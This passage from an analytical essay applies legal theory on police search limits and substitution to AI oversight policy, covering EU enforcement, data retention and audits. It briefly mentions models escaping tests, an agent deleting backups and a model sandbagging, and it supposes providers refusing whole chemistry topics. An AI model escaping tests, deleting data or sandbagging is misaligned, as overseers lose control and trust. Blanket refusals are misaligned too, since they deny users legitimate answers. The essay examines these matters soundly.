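As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation of a general-purpose model under Article 92, any restriction on selling one, or any fine under Article 101. So no provider was known to have lost access to the European market for refusing to let the Commission examine its model.

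The Commission could go from written questions to formal proceedings and a fine without evaluating a model. A refusal of access could explain that choice only if the Commission had first asked for access. In an open letter that Uuk describes, signatories urge the EU to use all its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines, and to build up its capacity to check providers' claims. The call for more capacity suggests that a shortage of staff or equipment could limit evaluations even where the law allows them.

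The Commission may also lack the power to act on some of the incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the breaches. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who argues that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. Even if the official is right, withdrawing the main model in the Hugging Face breach from sale would achieve nothing, because OpenAI never sold it.

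## Whether the argument proves too much

Suppose a proposed law would forbid chatbot providers from storing consumers' conversations for more than a day. An opponent objects that providers would then refuse to discuss chemistry with anyone, so students and farmers would lose a useful service and providers would learn less about who was misusing it. The opponent may be right about this shift in oversight, but needs four more premises to conclude that the law is a mistake. Providers must still want to catch misuse enough to pay for another method. A workable replacement must exist. The replacement must be worse overall, after counting the good that the law does. And it must be impractical to limit the replacement too.

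A provider loses customers when it refuses questions. A provider that cared little about misuse might refuse nothing and accept catching fewer abusers. The University of Vermont handbook's extract about lawsuits against the police calls this kind of retreat "overdeterrence writ large". The public might be worse off, but it would have less oversight rather than cruder oversight, and the opponent would need different evidence to show that.

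Whether a cruder method could replace a restricted one depends on the type of misuse. Software can recognise a question about nerve agents, so a provider can refuse to discuss the subject. Fraud is harder to detect, because a letter that cheats a pensioner may look like any other business letter. If a provider could no longer compare conversations over time, it might have no other way to detect fraud.

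Even a cruder replacement may not be worse overall. A model that refuses to discuss chemistry might prevent more poisonings than monitoring did, and users would benefit from having their conversations deleted sooner. OpenAI knowingly accepts cruder grading by hiding reasoning traces from graders, so that the traces stay informative.

Finally, the legislature could require providers to answer any question answered in a school textbook. If that rule worked, the legislature could pass both, and the opponent's argument would be a reason to add the second rule rather than drop the first. If any of the four premises is false, the opponent has not shown that the law is a mistake, though it may be one for other reasons.

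### An argument against every limit

Any limit that makes one method harder to use makes the others relatively easier. If that alone were an objection to a limit, it would be an objection to every limit. American police usually need a warrant to search a home, which makes street stops relatively easier, and a ban on beating confessions out of suspects does the same for fingerprinting. Hardly anyone would call either rule a mistake for that reason, and people who support the ban on beatings want the police to switch to fingerprints.

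An argument proves too much when it also supports conclusions that even its supporters would reject. The substitution argument does this if people make it without claiming that a workable replacement exists and that the replacement is worse. With those claims included, it counts against only some limits.

Suppose the warrant rule prevents 100 house searches a year, each of which would do 4 units of harm, and the police make 300 extra street stops instead, each doing 1 unit. The rule prevents 400 units of harm and causes 300, so total harm falls even though the number of intrusions rises. Total harm would rise only if the police made more than 400 extra stops. In general, if a limit prevents *n* uses of a method that each do harm *a*, and leads to *m* uses of another that each do harm *b*, total harm rises only if *m* × *b* is greater than *n* × *a*.

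This calculation ignores any difference in how many crimes the police solve. It also ignores who suffers the harm. Stuntz could still object to a rule that reduced total harm by moving it from householders to poorer people on the street, because his argument was about both how much privacy there is and how the law distributes it.

### When switching is the purpose

Kerr (2016) argued in *An Economic Understanding of Search and Seizure Law* that the purpose of a rule may be to move the police to other methods. Kerr, who also co-wrote the study of ways around encryption, compared police investigations to a coal plant. Its owner doesn't pay for the damage the smoke does to other people, so the plant burns too much coal. Likewise, the police don't bear most of the harm their searches do to suspects, families and neighbours, so they search too much unless the law stops them.

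Kerr expressed the public value of any step in an investigation as *P* × *V* − *Ci* − *Ce*. *P* is how much the step raises the chance of solving the crime and convicting someone. *V* is the value of that conviction in preventing future crime, minus the cost of the punishment. *Ci* is the internal cost, which includes salaries, equipment, officers' time and the danger they face. *Ce* is the external cost, such as lost privacy, broken doors and fear in the neighbourhood.

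Officers consider the chance and value of a conviction because voters want crimes solved and colleagues respect a big arrest. They consider internal costs because they or their departments bear them. But Kerr expected them to neglect external costs, because suspects and their neighbours have little political influence and some officers think suspects deserve the trouble.

In Kerr's main example, a thief has hidden a stolen necklace in one of a town's ten houses. Finding it is worth 30 to society. Breaking into a house and searching it costs the police 1 and everyone else 4. The police could instead ask a householder for permission. Half of householders would agree, and a search with permission costs everyone else only 1. A refusal costs the police only 0.1. Or the police could spend 5 on an investigation, with a 50 per cent chance of finding enough evidence for a warrant. If they got one,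 they would have a two-thirds chance of finding the necklace in the house they searched. The table shows the average results. The row for repeated break-ins extends Kerr's figures.

| What the police do | Expected benefit | Internal cost | External cost | Net benefit to the public | Net benefit if police ignore external costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into one house | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
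| Ask one householder | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Investigate and seek a warrant | 10 | 5.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Break into houses until they find the necklace | 30 | 5.5 | 22 | 2.5 | 24.5 |

Kerr concluded that the law should block break-ins without a warrant and leave the police to ask permission or investigate, and that this switch would benefit the public. But his example is inconsistent, because he judges the break-ins' value to the public one house at a time while expecting the police to go from house to house until they find the necklace. If they did, they would search 5.5 houses on average and be certain to find it, so the public would gain 2.5, the same as from the warrant.

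Raising the external cost of each break-in from 4 to 5 would restore Kerr's result, because searching until the police found the necklace would then cost 33 in all, more than the 30 it is worth. The general argument therefore still holds, but a small error in estimating harm can change which method looks best.

Kerr accepted that nobody can measure these costs case by case. Courts instead make general rules, and he thought they often compare the likely results intuitively, by asking whether a looser rule would lead to widespread abuse. In 1972, for example, the Supreme Court required the government to get a warrant before wiretapping people in domestic security cases, reasoning that this would do much to prevent abuse without seriously hindering legitimate investigations. Kerr did not claim to show that existing law makes the public better off, which would take studies he thought might be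 impossible.

The law professor Daniel Solove gave Stuntz a similar, less formal answer. TeachPrivacy's *Privacy + Security Blog* records their exchange over an essay by Stuntz in *The New Republic*. Solove suggested that privacy rules might discourage quick, easy measures and make officials look for ones whose security benefits outweigh their drawbacks. According to TeachPrivacy, Stuntz supported his preference for limits on use by noting that Americans tell the tax authorities a great deal about their finances with little complaint.

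Kerr and Stuntz agreed that legal limits move the police from one method to another, but their accounts differ mainly in where the police end up. The law Kerr describes rules out some harmful methods but lets officers choose among the rest according to their own priorities. They may choose a method that does serious harm to other people if it remains lightly regulated. Kerr acknowledged, for example, that a street stop can be deeply humiliating. Similarly, a tax on coal does good if power stations switch to wind, but not if they switch to a dirtier fuel.

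The external harms of AI oversight include harmless users' loss of privacy and the answers they no longer get. Providers have more reason than the police to care about these harms, because dissatisfied customers can leave. When banks objected to Anthropic's data retention, the company built a less intrusive system, though no law required it. Customers with less bargaining power are more like Kerr's householder and may need a rule to protect them.

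### The trouble with keeping count

In *Government Hacking* (2018), Jonathan Mayer, a lawyer and computer scientist, wrote that hacking was the natural substitute for methods that encryption and anonymising software had blocked, and that the police were already switching to it. But he warned judges against building legal theories on this kind of substitution.

He opened with a case from 2007, when someone sent a school in Washington state nine bomb threats in little more than a week. The local police could not trace the sender because he had routed his traffic through computers in Italy and the Czech Republic. FBI agents wrote a fake Associated Press article that flattered the sender's skill and sent him the link. Opening it installed software that reported his computer's internet address to the FBI. He turned out to be a student at the school. The replacement method was more deceptive than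 asking an internet company for a name, but it identified the right person.

Mayer's objection was to two earlier theories of Kerr's, not to Stuntz's argument. In 2009 Kerr argued that the Fourth Amendment should not protect technologies that let criminals move their activities out of public view. In that theory, the people who switch methods are criminals. In 2011 Kerr generalised the theory into "equilibrium adjustment", the idea that courts should respond to new technology by restoring the previous balance between privacy and police power.

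Drawing on the law professors Paul Ohm and David Sklansky, Mayer objected that nobody can say which balance courts should restore. For government hacking, it could be the balance of 1791, when the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, or 1990, when Tim Berners-Lee developed the web. Even with an agreed date, courts would have to add up different kinds of gains and losses. Anonymising software hides criminals but also protects dissidents under repressive governments. Hacking catches criminals but is hard for courts to supervise and can easily hit the wrong target. Mayer thought judges could weigh these only by relying on values from outside the theory.

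His objection about dates is weaker against the substitution argument, which compares what overseers would do from now on with and without a rule. But the objection does affect what counts as a restriction. Most outside assessments of AI already rely on public information and products, so a developer that refuses to show auditors its model's internals may be taking nothing away from them. The same refusal is a severe restriction if the baseline is what the developer's own staff can see.

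Gains and losses in AI oversight are hard to add up because no common unit exists for comparing a student's unanswered question with a stranger reading a patient's messages. Stuntz thought the size of the effects he described was probably unknowable. A common unit is unnecessary when a replacement is worse on every count, because it reveals less, burdens more harmless people and exposes more secrets. But most replacements in AI oversight are better in some respects and worse in others, so the difficulty remains for them.

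Mayer also argued that this kind of reasoning had already misled judges. In several cases the FBI had hacked computers to find the internet addresses of people who used Tor, an anonymising program, and some judges ruled that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. One wrote that a defendant could not hide "his deviant behavior through Internet tricks". In Mayer's reading, these judges reasoned that because the police could have obtained such an address without a warrant before Tor existed, they should still be able to.

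If courts always reasoned this way, each new privacy protection would entitle the police to a new way around it that needs no warrant. Mayer called this a "ratchet-up effect" and thought it perverse, because people who take more care to protect their privacy usually have a stronger claim to legal protection. A regulator could make the same mistake about AI by treating every promise to delete conversations as a loss of oversight that it must make up elsewhere, and users would then never gain any privacy overall.

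The evidence that the theory misled judges is mixed. Mayer lists 21 opinions holding that the Fourth Amendment covers this kind of hacking and 16 holding that it does not. The later opinions mostly favoured protection, which he attributes to judges learning from one another. He says the judges who wrote the earliest opinions against protection seem to have taken their reasoning from prosecutors' briefs, so a theory of balance may have had little influence on them.

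### Seidman's response to Stuntz

Stuntz thought street stops were worse than they needed to be because judges paid so little attention to force. In *The problems with privacy's problem*, Louis Michael Seidman disputed part of this account of the law. He was responding to Stuntz's 1995 article, not to the argument about relative costs, which came four years later. But if judges already regulate force more than Stuntz supposed, moving the police from houses to the street does less harm.

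Stuntz argued that courts cannot protect secrets consistently without undermining ordinary regulation, because governments routinely demand private information. He thought consistent protection would return the United States to the era of *Lochner v. New York*, a 1905 decision now associated with courts defending a private sphere against economic regulation. Seidman agreed that protecting secrets conflicts with regulation but thought criminal procedure had largely adapted to the conflict.

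Seidman's clearest evidence was the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. The police may take blood by force from someone they suspect of drunk driving, but may not make her state the date of her sixth birthday, even though the blood test may reveal more. Seidman explained that the police can take blood against a person's will, but she can answer a question only by using her will. He concluded that the law protects her from being made to cooperate rather than protecting her secrets. He also pointed out that the Fourth Amendment rarely forbids a search absolutely, since the police can usually go ahead if they have enough evidence.

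In *Reply*, Stuntz (1995) agreed with Seidman about the Fifth Amendment, and also that the Fourth tends to apply only when an officer confronts a suspect. But he thought Seidman had overlooked that even in those confrontations, the law restricts what officers look at far more than how roughly they behave.

According to Stuntz, Seidman also raised the deeper problem that nobody can identify a private sphere without first choosing a baseline, and no baseline is more natural than another. A government with power over almost everything can extract consent to almost anything by threatening to use that power. Stuntz conceded that Seidman might be right, and that no theory of constitutional privacy could survive if he was. But Stuntz thought limits on violence would survive, because no government has a general right to club people in the street.

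Stuntz believed that judges could regulate rough treatment by the police as well as searches, and he wanted them to give it more of their attention. He was therefore not arguing that the police would inevitably turn to something worse if judges restricted searches. Anyone who cites him to show that a limit on AI oversight must backfire leaves out this remedy.

### Limiting the replacement as well

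Governments sometimes limit a replacement once they notice it. American police can track phones with cell-site simulators. In September 2015 the Department of Justice began requiring its agents to get a search warrant before using one, and the Department of Homeland Security adopted nearly the same rule a month later. Mayer cites both rules, and adds that the Department of Justice insisted on warrants for hacking when the FBI was prepared to do without them. He wanted courts to always require the stricter kind of warrant used for wiretaps before allowing hacking.

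Congress was less willing to act. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to ban hacking that infects the computers of a website's visitors, but when Mayer wrote, the bill had only five cosponsors in the Senate and six in the House of Representatives. Opponents of a limit may therefore be right that nobody will restrict the replacement, even though somebody could.

A second limit can push the overseer towards a third method. These shifts need not continue indefinitely, because few methods can do the same job, but an overseer facing enough limits may stop checking altogether. Limiting both methods together can work better. In the earlier example, a rule that doubled the cost of both methods would have left the overseer using A, because A would still have made a profit of 10 and B would have made none.

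Some replacements for a restricted oversight method are easier to regulate than others. A data-protection law can limit how long a provider keeps a copy of a user's passport. Regulating which questions a chatbot must answer would be much harder, since the provider can claim that almost any refusal is a safety measure. The objection to restricting an oversight method is therefore more persuasive when the likely replacement is a refusal than when it is an identity check.

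### When methods work together

If two methods are complements, restricting one makes the other less useful, so the overseer has less reason to switch to it. In Kerr's terms, losing access to a model's training data may lower *P*, the chance of success, for tests of its outputs. If it does, the prediction that auditors will do more output testing fails.

If two oversight methods are complements, limiting one weakens both. This may damage oversight more than limiting one of two substitutes, because an auditor who can switch loses only the difference between the methods. Opponents of a limit may therefore be right to oppose it, even if they are wrong that it would shift oversight toward cruder methods.

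When coffee becomes more expensive, people tend to buy more tea, a substitute, and less coffee creamer, a complement. Similarly, if auditors lose access to training data and then run more output tests, they are probably treating the tests as a substitute. If they run fewer, the methods may be complements, or the auditors may be doing less work overall.

The same two oversight methods can be substitutes for detecting one kind of fault and complements for detecting another. A monitor can catch an agent deleting a company's backups from its actions alone, but may need both the actions and the reasoning trace to judge whether a model is sandbagging. Anyone who claims that one method can replace the other should therefore specify the kind of fault.

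### The overseer's own choice

An overseer that warns it will do something worse if one method is restricted is partly describing its own choice. A provider that has to stop storing conversations could check each message as it arrives, hire more investigators or accept a smaller profit instead of refusing questions about chemistry. If it refuses them because that is cheaper, the harm results from its decision as well as the rule.

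Stuntz borrowed a test for such threats from the legal scholar Seth Kreimer. Under this test, the government is bluffing if it would not use its greater power after losing the lesser one. Stuntz compared this to the questions courts ask about blackmail and about contracts signed under pressure.

Stuntz's 1995 article gives a good example from *Florida v. Jimeno*. An officer asked a driver for permission to search his car for drugs and said he would seek a warrant if the driver refused. The driver agreed. Stuntz doubted that the officer had enough evidence for a warrant. With that much evidence, the officer could have searched the car without a warrant.

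An overseer can sincerely state what it will do and still be wrong about what other options it has. Anthropic meant it when it made data retention a condition of using its strongest models. But within about three months it had announced a system that let business customers keep the data themselves, so retaining the data and refusing access had not been the only possible choices.

Some overseers have much more choice than others. A large developer sets its own budget and decides what access to grant. An outside auditor with a fixed fee and three weeks may have no better method available. In that case, its warning that a restriction would lead to cruder oversight is closer to a forecast than a threat. The developer may also benefit from a looser rule, which is a reason to check its predictions more carefully.

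But if providers would refuse to discuss chemistry, students would go without answers no matter whose fault it was. Legislators who expect this should account for it when they write the rule, even if they think the providers would be behaving badly.

### What an opponent of a limit should show

These criticisms narrow the substitution argument, but it is still useful. Anyone who uses it against a limit should name the replacement that overseers would probably adopt and show that it is worse, not just that oversight will shift.

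An opponent of the law on stored conversations would need evidence that providers would respond by refusing whole subjects. The law would still allow them to check messages as they arrive instead, and they might also analyse conversations in groups before deleting them, using a less intrusive tool such as Clio. The opponent should then estimate how many legitimate questions providers would refuse and how much misuse they would miss, and compare these losses with the privacy users would gain. It would also help to explain why a rule against excessive refusals would not work.

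These estimates will often be rough, but demanding exact figures would be unfair, since supporters of the law can seldom measure the privacy it protects either. Legislators could improve later estimates by requiring providers to report how often they refuse questions on a few subjects, starting some months before the law takes effect. If refusals rose soon after the law took effect at providers that had to change their storage, but not at those that had never kept conversations for more than a day, the opponent would have good evidence of a switch.
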